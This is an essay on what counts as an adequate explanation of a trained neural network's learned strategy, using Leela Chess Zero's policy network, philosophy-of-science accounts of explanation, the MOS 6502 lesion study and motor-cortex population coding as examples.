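# What counts as an adequate explanation of a trained neural network's learned strategy

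## How a game-playing network chooses a move, and what there is to explain

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted by a training procedure rather than written by a programmer. Neural networks can play chess, Go, Othello and other board games, and some play better than any human. Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained network produces its outputs. Board games suit this research well because their rules are exact and a researcher can change a single piece in a position and examine the network again.

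A complete record of a network's weights and computations does not by itself explain how the network chooses a move. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that the code for a strong Go network fills a few computer screens and that students learn to understand it. After training, the programmers also have every weight and can compute any intermediate quantity. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew could say how such a network picks one Go move over another, except by pointing at the weights and the arithmetic. They suggested this is partly because knowledge drawn from a complicated game may have no compact description. Researchers have learned a good deal about the insides of particular networks since 2019, but access to the weights is still not enough to explain a network's choices.

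### From a position to a probability for each move

The smallest part of a network is the unit. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation for that input. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every position. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector.

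Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program built around such a network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) analyze the same version of the network, which is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and keeps a vector for each one. Leela's network keeps a vector for each of the 64 squares of the board.

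For each square, the network starts with 112 numbers that record what stood there in the current position and the seven before it, along with general facts such as castling rights. Another 64 numbers encode which squares a piece could reach from that square in one move. The network first converts these numbers into a 768-number vector for each square, and 15 successive layers then update the 64 vectors. In each layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes, for every pair of squares, how much of one square's vector should flow into the other's. A second step then processes each square's vector separately. The state after each layer therefore consists of 64 × 768 = 49,152 activations. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million weights in this network and Sandmann and colleagues count about 95 million, too many in either case for a person to read through.

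Two main output heads, small sets of extra layers, turn the final vectors into something a chess player can use. (A third, minor head estimates how many moves remain in the game.) The value head gives three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss. The policy head gives the moves. It computes one vector for each square as a starting point and another for each square as a destination, and multiplies them together to get a score z for every from–to pair, with some extra machinery for pawn promotion. It then discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities:

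p(m) = exp(z_m) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

A policy network gives each possible move in a position a probability. Under the softmax formula, the logarithm of p(A)/p(B) equals z_A − z_B, the difference between the two moves' scores, so we can always say that the network preferred A to B because A's score was higher. Anyone can then trace the two scores back through 15 layers of multiplication and addition. Every step of that trace is correct, but as Lillicrap and Kording found, a reader can follow the whole computation and still not understand how the network chooses its moves.

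### The search around the network

The network by itself takes one position and produces its probabilities in a single pass. The program that enters tournaments, the engine, does far more work per move. It follows the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, and builds a tree of possible continuations. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes a loop with three steps:

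1. Starting from the position on the board, the search follows one move after another down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position. The policy head supplies a prior P for each move available there, and the value head supplies an estimate of the outcome.
3. The estimate travels back up the path. At each position on the way, the search adds one to a visit count N and updates Q, the average of all estimates below that point.

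To decide which move to follow in the first step, the search picks the one with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

where N_total counts the visits to the parent position and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 2 and the search has visited a position 100 times. One move has a prior of 0.60, an average value of 0.30 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.30 + 2 × 0.60 × 10/81, or about 0.45. Another has a prior of only 0.05 and no visits. AlphaZero assigns such a move a value of zero (Leela uses a slightly different rule), and it scores 0 + 2 × 0.05 × 10/1 = 1.0. The next visit goes to the neglected move. A low prior thus delays a move without ruling it out, and if the positions behind it turn out well, Q rises and more visits follow. When the budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

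Search also supplies the training data. The engine plays games against itself, and for each position in those games the training procedure adjusts the weights to bring the policy head's probabilities closer to each move's share of the search visits. If 700 of 800 visits went to one move, the target for that move is 0.875. The value head learns to predict the result of the game. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Overview*, the loop then repeats with the updated network. The version in the two studies differs slightly, because its developers trained it on search results from an earlier network. The training procedure penalises a mismatch in the output but does not specify how the network should arrive at its probabilities, so any arrangement of weights that reduces the mismatch is acceptable. The network's learned strategy, meaning the regularities by which it turns positions into moves, including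 positions that were not in its training data, is therefore a by-product of training that researchers have to find by studying the network.

Leela's software can also run with almost no search. In its "policyhead" mode it evaluates one position and returns the move with the highest probability. In "valuehead" mode it evaluates each position one move ahead and returns the move that leads to the best one. Estimates of how well the policy network plays on its own vary. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only a Leela policy network, slightly smaller than theirs, and reached ratings above 2600 in the faster forms of the game. Sandmann and colleagues ran their own bot with the larger network, and its ratings were 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. Their bot drew its first five moves at random according to the network's probabilities, which may account for part of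 the gap. Both bots' ratings are those of a strong player. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network as having grandmaster strength from its policy alone. The full engine is much stronger. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that it has beaten Stockfish, the perennial computer champion, in major tournaments.

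The engine and the policy network therefore need different kinds of explanation. For the engine, "the search spent most of its visits on that move" explains the choice, and one can inspect the search tree to see which replies it considered. The policy network has no search tree, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. If it takes later moves into account at all, as Jenner and colleagues argue it does in some positions, it must do so within those 15 layers.

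### Four things that "why did it play that?" can mean

Someone who watches a policy network put most of its probability on a surprising move, and asks why, may want to know any of the following:

- why the network preferred this move to that one in this position;
- what strategy, holding across many positions, the move belongs to;
- how training produced a network with that strategy;
- why the strategy wins games.

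One of the puzzles in Jenner and colleagues' paper shows how these differ. White's only winning first move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

A chess teacher would explain the knight move by showing the mate. That fully answers why the move wins, but it involves only the pieces and the rules, not the network. The answer would be the same if a coin toss had picked the move.

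Two networks could both give the knight move a probability of 0.9 for different reasons, though the teacher's answer would be the same for both. In the first, some activations represent the rook's arrival on h4, and the high score for the knight move depends on them. The second represents no later moves. Its weights raise the score of a knight move to g6 whenever the pieces around the enemy king stand in a certain pattern, because such moves did well in the training games. The mate is therefore part of the reason for the first network's preference, but at most part of the reason why the second network learned the pattern. If a pawn on f4 blocked the rook's path from d4 to h4, the first network's score for the knight move should drop, while the second's might hardly change.

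Knowing the strategy does not establish why the network chose a particular move either. "It gives up material when checkmate follows" might describe a network correctly in nine positions out of ten, and the knight move might come from the tenth, where something else raised the score. Conversely, a perfect account of what raised the knight move's score on one board does not establish what the network would do if the position changed slightly.

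Explaining how a network learned its strategy also leaves out why it prefers one move to another. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared versions of AlphaZero's network from different stages of training. Early on, material balance best predicted how the network valued a position, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. Many human chess concepts also became readable from the activations at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was changing fast. These results help explain how the network came to play as it does, but not why the finished network gives a particular knight sacrifice a probability of 0.9 and a quiet rook move 0.02.

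Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Their reason is that a network's learning rule, architecture and objective fit on a few pages, while its trained weights do not, and neuroscientists face the same problem with brains. This may well be good advice about where to direct research, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about the Go move, because the same learning rule is behind every move the network makes, good or bad.

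Biologists have long separated questions in this way. Niko Tinbergen distinguished the mechanism behind an animal's behaviour, its development in the individual, its function, and its evolutionary history. *Concept 1*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development web page on the study of "machine behaviour", applies his scheme to machines. The four questions about a chess move only partly match Tinbergen's, because two concern mechanism, one for a single move and the other for play in general, and none concerns evolutionary history.

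The vision scientist David Marr divided explanations differently, into three levels: what a system computes, what procedure it uses, and what hardware runs that procedure. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) urges interpretability researchers to adopt these levels. Its example is a supermarket cash register, which computes sums by adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The paper finds that interpretability work has concentrated on the hardware level, which for a network means its parts, and has neglected what the system as a whole is doing. Marr's levels do not replace the four questions, since an answer about one knight move or about a general strategy can be given at any of the three levels.

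### Reading and altering activations

Researchers can read and overwrite every activation in a network, which they can't do with the neurons in a grandmaster's brain. Three techniques account for most of the experiments on game-playing networks.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property, such as what stands on a given square, from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the use of probes on language models. If a probe predicts well, the activations contain the information in a form the probe can read, but the network may not use it, as both *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and McGrath and colleagues point out.

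Ablation removes part of a network's computation, commonly by setting some activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, and measures how the output changes. Zero is the easiest replacement value to use, but according to *The Hydra Effect* (2023) it usually puts the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a form of activation patching that overwrites some activations during one run with the values they took in an earlier run on a different input. In the knight puzzle, a researcher could run the network on the original position, replace only the vector for h4 with the one from the position with the extra pawn on f4, and measure how far the probability of the knight move falls. A large fall means that the original vector for h4 carried something the output depended on, and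 that the extra pawn changed it.

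## What philosophers of science require of an explanation

A true description can fail to explain anything, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what an explanation adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species accurately without explaining why it looks or behaves as it does. A printout of a network's weights likewise describes the network without explaining its strategy. The main philosophical accounts differ over what such a description lacks. The knight puzzle, in which White gives up a knight on g6, Black must capture it, and the rook mates on h4, shows how they differ.

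Suppose again that the knight move gets a probability of 0.9 and a quiet rook move gets 0.02. A look-ahead network could produce these numbers, with a score for the knight move that depends on activations representing the rook's arrival on h4. A pattern network could also produce them, even though it represents no later moves and responds to a pattern of pieces around the enemy king.

### Deriving the move from laws

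Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the event. One of their examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. They set four requirements:

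1. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises.
2. The premises must include general laws, and the derivation must need them.
3. It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the premises by experiment or observation.
4. The premises must be true.

An argument of this kind could also have predicted the event if someone had made it beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim considered an explanation incomplete if it could not have done so.

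The full arithmetic trace of the network's computation comes close to meeting these requirements for the knight move. It derives the output of 0.9 from the encoded position and the weights. But its only general premises are the rules of arithmetic and the assumption that the computer follows them, which hold just as well for a network that blunders. A law about chess networks would be more like "a network trained in this way gives its highest probability to any sacrifice that forces mate in two". Researchers are unlikely to find one without exceptions, and they would also have to show that it was a law rather than a coincidence. Hempel contrasted the law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the claim that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, which could only be true by accident. A regularity that holds in 10,000 test positions could be of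 either kind. Biology has a similar problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, since even Mendel's law of segregation has exceptions. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such generalisations laws or to accept that explanations can do without laws.

Hempel later also allowed statistical laws if they make the event highly probable. That is too generous for our purposes, because if the rule "it gives up material when checkmate follows" held in nine positions out of ten, it would count as explaining the knight move even in the tenth.

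Derivations can also run in the wrong direction. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, if a policy network gives the knight move a probability of 0.9 and the rook move 0.02, the softmax formula implies that the knight move's score exceeds the rook move's by ln(0.9/0.02), or about 3.8. This deduction is valid but does not explain the scores, because the network computes the scores first and the probabilities from them.

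### What would have changed the move

James Woodward's account in *Making Things Happen* (2003) gets the direction of causation right. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) summarises his criterion: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. Overwriting the knight move's score changes the move's probability, but overwriting the probability afterwards doesn't change the score.

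For Woodward, an explanation answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions by showing how the outcome would have changed under other conditions. The generalisation behind it needs to hold only over some range of changes. Adding the extra pawn on f4 is one such change, and it should affect the look-ahead network's probability for the knight move much more than the pattern network's. But if an empty f4 is part of the pattern, both probabilities will fall, and this test won't distinguish the networks. A researcher then has to keep the board fixed and intervene inside the network, for example by replacing the activations that supposedly represent the rook on h4.

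Taken literally, the criterion makes almost everything in a network a cause. Attention heads mix information from all 64 squares and the outputs vary continuously, so changing nearly any activation would shift the knight move's probability at least very slightly. The definition includes no threshold, so anyone who uses it has to decide how big a change matters.

### Parts, activities and the mapping requirement

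Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed in 2000 that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, which consists of entities and activities organised so that they produce the phenomenon. A mechanism runs from set-up conditions to termination conditions. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this account to image-recognition networks. The entities in these networks include units, filters and layers, the activities include the operations they perform, and the process runs from an input image to the probabilities of the possible labels.

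A mechanistic explanation of the knight move would trace the steps from the encoded position to the 0.9, naming the parts that matter and what each contributes. These might include an attention head that carries information from the vector for h4 to the one for g6, and the part of the policy head that turns this information into a higher score. To build such an explanation, researchers first divide the task into operations, such as finding Black's forced reply and checking the rook's path, and then show which parts of the network carry out each one. Rabiza warns that single units, the obvious candidates, are often poor parts for this purpose because a unit's arithmetic in isolation does not show what it contributes to the whole.

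David Kaplan and Craver turned the mechanistic view into a test for models of the brain in 2011. In an explanatory model, the variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. The model may leave things out. In the rule "if mate follows, the score is high", the score corresponds to something in the network. "Mate follows" meets the requirement only if something in the network carries that information and the score depends on it. The look-ahead network satisfies this condition and the pattern network does not, even if the rule predicts their moves equally well.

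### Unification and contrast

Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that science explains by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. A pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them in, and the instructions must be strict enough that the template doesn't fit just anything. To explain the knight move, we would need a template that also derives the network's preferences in thousands of other positions, for instance "in this position, this move leads by forced replies to mate, so its score exceeds every other score". The template "the network prefers the move to which it gives the highest probability" isn't strict enough, because it fits every position.

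A harder case for Kitcher is the template "the network prefers the objectively best move". It is strict, because a strong engine can identify that move, and for a strong network it covers a large share of positions. But it is the chess teacher's explanation on a larger scale, and it applies to both the pattern network and the look-ahead network. Kitcher could answer that the activations are facts too, and that a good template should let us derive them along with the moves. This would rule out the template, but only by bringing the network's internals back into what has to be explained.

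Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question has a topic, a set of alternatives to it, and a standard for what counts as relevant. People usually leave the alternatives and the standard unstated. "Why the knight move rather than the rook move?" and "Why this knight move rather than another one?" may have different answers in the same network, because only differences between scores affect the ratio of two probabilities. Suppose some activation adds 1.5 to the score of every knight move. This multiplies the odds of the knight move to g6 against the rook move by e^1.5, or about 4.5, but doesn't change its odds against another knight move, so the activation helps answer the first question but is irrelevant to the second.

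Standards of relevance also vary. A chess student may want facts about the board, while an engineer may want facts about the activations. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that, unless van Fraassen restricts what can count as relevant, almost any truth could explain almost anything to someone with odd enough standards. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that in a thoroughly pragmatic theory, explanation still depends partly on context even after we make the context explicit. Chess networks give little support to such a theory. Once someone specifies which two moves to compare and asks for causes inside the network, an experiment can show, regardless of who is asking, whether the h4 activations raised one move's score relative to the other's.

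### Whether an algorithm explains without its implementation

If we want causes inside the network, we still have to decide how much of the machinery to mention. Marr's three levels, computational, algorithmic and implementation, are useful here. Besides what a system computes, the computational level covers why that goal is appropriate, and besides the procedure, the algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place a network's matrix multiplications at the implementation level, along with the hardware that performs them, and note that researchers already know essentially everything formal there is to know about it. (Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that looks for causal explanations in a network's internals.)

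The look-ahead network and the pattern network share a computational-level description, since training pushes both to match the results of search, but their algorithms differ. An explanation can reasonably stop at the algorithm, because the same look-ahead procedure could run in Leela's transformer, in another type of network, or in handwritten code, and a pawn on f4 would affect its choice in the same way each time. But researchers can't infer the procedure from the moves alone, because different procedures can produce the same moves. They also need evidence from the network's activations, even if the finished explanation mentions few of them.

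Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires that the intermediate values the explanation predicts closely match the network's activations at each layer.

Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that some explanations do not need the mapping that Kaplan and Craver require. In a 2014 paper she discussed computations that recur in many parts of the brain, such as dividing one neuron's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours. Different cellular mechanisms may carry out this division in different places, so listing the components in one place does not explain why the division is so common. She favours the explanation that it codes information efficiently.

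Suppose, similarly, that researchers examined chess networks of many designs and found that all of them subtract the number of defenders around a king from the number of attackers, because the result predicts the outcome of search well and takes few layers to compute. This would explain why networks trained this way contain the subtraction, but it would not show that the subtraction produced the 0.9 in the knight puzzle. On that question, Kaplan and Craver's requirement seems right.

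The disagreement is smaller than it looks. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and colleagues, points out that every model omits some features of its target and deliberately misrepresents others. A model needs to be accurate only about the features that the modeller attributes to the target. For example, someone who says that a network checks the rook's path before scoring the knight move is making a testable claim about the order of those steps, but not about which attention heads do the checking.

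Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins keep Kaplan and Craver's mapping but apply it to what they call runnable abstractions, which omit much of the physical detail but keep enough to produce the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take "runnable" to mean that someone could turn the explanation into a program. "The network senses danger around the king" fails this test. An explanation would pass if it described a procedure that lists Black's legal replies, checks whether the rook then has a clear path to a mating square, and adds a fixed amount to the move's score if it does. Someone could write that procedure as code and try it on any position. The test helps expose gaps that a chess player would fill in without noticing.

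Runnability alone is a weak requirement, because the network's own code runs, and so does an unrelated program that happens to choose the same moves. An adequate explanation therefore also depends on how the program maps onto the network. Colaço and colleagues say it is far from obvious how Cao and Yamins's mapping to the brain works. Mapping is easier for artificial networks because researchers can intervene on them freely, and the theory of causal abstraction uses such interventions to define exactly when an algorithm corresponds to a network.

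### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions and virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, combine several of these traditions into a framework for comparing explanations of neural networks. An explanation first has to satisfy four conditions to be valid:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the network and not the larger system around it. An account of Leela's search tree does not qualify.
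- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to real entities within the network. "Ambition" does not qualify unless someone can say what in the network it refers to.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. A correlation between exposed kings and knight sacrifices does not qualify.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

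These conditions set the scope of a research field as much as they define explanation. The companion paper on the philosophy of interpretability describes the field's focus on model-level explanations as "historically contingent". An account of Leela's search can be a good explanation of what the engine does, even though it isn't a model-level explanation.

The arithmetic trace satisfies all four conditions, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a valid explanation but not a good one. Millière and Buckner are stricter. They think a complete mathematical description of a language model would, on its own, be useless as a genuine explanation of what the model does in a specific context. Both pairs consider the trace inadequate, but in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework the reason has to come from explanatory virtues, the properties they use to rank valid explanations. They give a formula for most of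 these virtues. Let E be an explanation and x₁, …, xₙ (together, x) the observations its author had when devising it.

**Accuracy.** Acc(E) = P(x | E)

An explanation's accuracy is the probability it gives to what researchers observed. If the explanation implies that the network would very probably prefer the knight move, and the network does prefer it, accuracy is high.

**Co-explanation.** CoEx(E) = log [P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

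This compares the probability of all the observations together under E with the probability they would have if they were independent under E. Suppose x₁ is the preference for the knight sacrifice and x₂ is a preference for a queen sacrifice in another position. An explanation that gives each a probability of 0.5, and both together 0.4, scores log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. If the two were independent, their joint probability would be 0.25 and the score would be zero. In this framework, unification is the average of the same quantity over the observations that might have occurred.

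If a network always gives the same output for the same input, an explanation can predict every observation with certainty. Each probability in the formula is then 1, so the explanation's co-explanation is log 1, which is zero. A ten-line algorithm that reproduced all of the network's moves would therefore score the same as a table listing them one by one, and only a measure of simplicity could distinguish the two.

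**Description length.** DL(E) = |E|_B

One measure of an explanation's simplicity is the number of bits needed to write it down for someone who already has the background theory B. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider the number of entities the explanation refers to and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They caution that these measures may rank explanations differently.

**Hard-to-varyness.** hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E), where k is a measure of complexity

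The idea of a hard-to-vary explanation comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises hv, its log accuracy minus its complexity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation has a log accuracy of −20 bits and a complexity of 100 bits, so hv is −120. Adding an exception for endgames raises the log accuracy to −12. If the exception takes 15 bits to state, hv falls to −127 and the original is better. If it takes 5 bits, hv rises to −117, so the original was easy to vary.

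Deutsch's example is the Greek myth in which winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. Without the grief and the underworld, the claim that winter comes every year predicts just as much. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons without such unnecessary details, and it correctly predicts that they are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, hard-to-varyness and fruitfulness as the most important virtues. Fruitfulness is P(x_I | E), the probability that the explanation gives to observations x_I that nobody had when devising it. They judge the arithmetic trace poor on all three. They are right about the fruitfulness of a trace of a single position, which predicts nothing about the next one. The complete set of weights, however, predicts every future output exactly, so its accuracy and fruitfulness are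 perfect and only its complexity counts against it. A good explanation therefore ranks above the raw weights only because it is simpler, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability research has yet to settle on a suitable measure of simplicity.

### Whether the virtues indicate truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a reliable indicator of truth. For evidence that their virtues indicate truth, they mostly cite Samuel Schindler's book *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018). The claim is more convincing for some virtues than for others.

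Of the requirements, fruitfulness, the ability to predict results not yet observed, has the strongest case. For example, general relativity predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun before Arthur Eddington measured it during the eclipse of 1919. A false theory could have produced the right number only by luck. For a chess network, the nearest equivalent is predicting the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried. Predicting moves in new positions is weaker evidence about causes, because a network that looks ahead and one that relies on patterns may choose the same move in most positions.

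Precise, falsifiable explanations are worth wanting because they gain more support when they pass a test, but precision alone is no sign of truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count "objects fall toward Earth at 9.8 metres per second squared" as more precise than "objects fall to the ground". The precise claim entails the vague one, so before any measurement it can't be more probable. Co-explanation can even mislead. Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo observe that conspiracy theories tend to be unusually good at connecting scattered facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who borrow the example, add that such theories' lack of simplicity is what usually counts against them.

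A great deal therefore depends on simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate its value by comparing Ptolemy's system, which put the Earth at the centre and needed many epicycles, with the Copernican one, in which they say the planets move around the sun in ellipses. But Copernicus used circles and epicycles. Kepler introduced the ellipses, and his system won partly because it fitted the observations better. The example therefore doesn't show that simplicity can identify the true theory when two fit equally well.

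Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, quotes a sharper objection, that a fixed preference for simple theories can no more indicate a truth that may be complex than a thermometer stuck at zero can indicate the temperature. A common reply from statistics is that a complicated model can fit the noise in a set of data and then predict badly, so a simpler model that fits equally well deserves more trust. This reply is weaker for neural networks than for most sciences, because researchers can repeat a measurement exactly and generate as many positions as they have the computing power to run. It still applies to some extent, since nobody can test every chess position.

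A better reply would be evidence that trained networks contain simple procedures. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network generalises to new inputs to the extent that it has picked up regularities in its training data, and that regularities make data compressible. They also acknowledge that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which they describe as a conjecture, holds that people can understand the procedures of networks that generalise. If the pattern network relies on 300 separate patterns, the true account of its play is long, and a preference for short explanations would lead researchers to the wrong one.

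Description length is also a problematic measure because it depends on the background theory B. "The knight sacrifice opens the h-file" is a short explanation for a chess player but a long one for somebody who must first learn what an open file is. The network's computation is the same in both cases, so the measure partly reflects the reader's convenience. Using the length of the shortest program reduces this problem, because changing the programming language changes the length by at most a constant, but that constant can be large compared with a short explanation.

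Convenience still has some value in an explanation. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A simple model of a visual neuron meets this criterion because scientists can see that more light in the region that excites the neuron should produce a stronger response. Neural networks trained on neural recordings predict the responses more accurately but are harder to understand. Chirimuuta concludes that understanding often comes from idealisations that are not literally true. Thompson replies, in effect, that people can fully understand and use a theory that is wrong, and she puts truth ahead of intelligibility.

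The rule "it gives up material when checkmate follows" illustrates both views. It is easy to apply and may predict most of the pattern network's sacrifices. It also misidentifies their cause, and it fails when the familiar pattern is on the board but a pawn on f4 prevents the mate. Testing the rule on that position gives evidence about whether it is true. The rule's shortness mainly makes its predictions easier to work out.

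## Population coding, where no single unit carries the information

Single units are the obvious parts from which to build a mechanistic explanation of a network. We could record when each unit in a layer is active and what goes wrong without it, and hope that the finished list explains how the network plays. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this kind of study on a microprocessor, a machine that engineers already understand completely.

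### Three video games on a known chip

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and analysed the results with standard methods from neuroscience.

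They could also compare their findings with the correct explanation of how the processor works, which most computer science undergraduates learn. The processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add the contents of two registers (small stores inside the chip), the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit, which adds them and stores the result. The adder in that unit is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

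In the lesion experiment, the counterpart of studying brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors. The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and one game's start-up happened to depend on some of them when another's did not. The chip therefore has no Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors, although the results might suggest that it does.

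Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had made the same point with an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. All the computers with faulty video have damaged video cards. She learns from this that the card is necessary for video, but not how it works.

Jonas and Kording also plotted tuning curves, which show how a cell's activity varies with some property of a stimulus or a movement. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike" and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five they displayed was directly related to brightness, and they suspected that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

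Finally, they analysed all the transistors together with non-negative matrix factorisation, a form of dimensionality reduction that approximates each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared signals, with no negative values. They chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 known signals inside the chip. Two of the six followed the phases of the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the design, but nobody could work out from them that the chip has registers and an adder, or how it carries out an instruction.

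The last result means we can't blame the failure only on studying transistors one at a time. Jonas and Kording offer other reasons. They simulated only the first seconds of each game, so much of what the chip can do never showed up in the data. They think the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled the code, for instance by making the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. They could also have looked for adders if they had suspected that the chip contained them. Researchers who study a chess network can avoid these mistakes by choosing the positions and testing specific hypotheses.

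Each transistor in a logic gate also has a definite function, but a brain or trained network may represent a quantity without any single unit dedicated to it.

### The population vector

The classic example comes from the motor cortex, a part of the brain involved in producing movement. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes early experiments in which a monkey moved a handle from a central light to one of eight lights around it. About 75% of the cells that were active during these movements had a preferred direction. They fired most when the arm moved that way and gradually less for directions further from it. Wang, Chen and Cui (2022), in *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, give the usual formula for such a cell:

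D = b + a cos(θ − PD)

Here D is the firing rate, θ is the direction of movement, PD is the preferred direction, b is the baseline rate, and a is how far the rate rises above or falls below it.

Because the curve is so broad, one cell's rate is a poor guide to direction. Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues therefore combined the cells. They gave each cell an arrow that pointed in its preferred direction if its rate was above baseline, and in the opposite direction if its rate was below. The sum of the arrows is the population vector.

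Suppose that four cells prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and that each fires at 20 + 10 cos(θ − PD) spikes per second. The arm moves at 30 degrees:

| Preferred direction | Rate | Rate minus 20 | Contribution towards 0° | Contribution towards 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 90° | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
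| Sum | | | 17.3 | 10.0 |

An arrow that goes 17.3 towards 0 degrees and 10 towards 90 degrees points at 30 degrees, which is correct. We could not have worked this out from the first cell alone, because it also fires at 28.7 when the arm moves at −30 degrees.

If we drop the first cell from the sum, the contribution towards 0 degrees falls to 8.7 and the estimate shifts to about 49 degrees. The other three cells still carry the missing information, since doubling the contribution of the 180-degree cell would bring the estimate back to 30 degrees. The error arises because the readout still uses weights that suited four cells.

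The size of the error also depends on how we remove the cell. Dropping it from the sum has the same effect as fixing its rate at 20, its average over all directions. If we instead set its rate to 0, the readout still subtracts 20, so the cell contributes an arrow of length 20 pointing opposite its preferred direction, and the estimate moves to about 139 degrees. Researchers who ablate a unit in a chess network face the same choice between zero and the average, and in a population code that choice can greatly change how important the unit appears.

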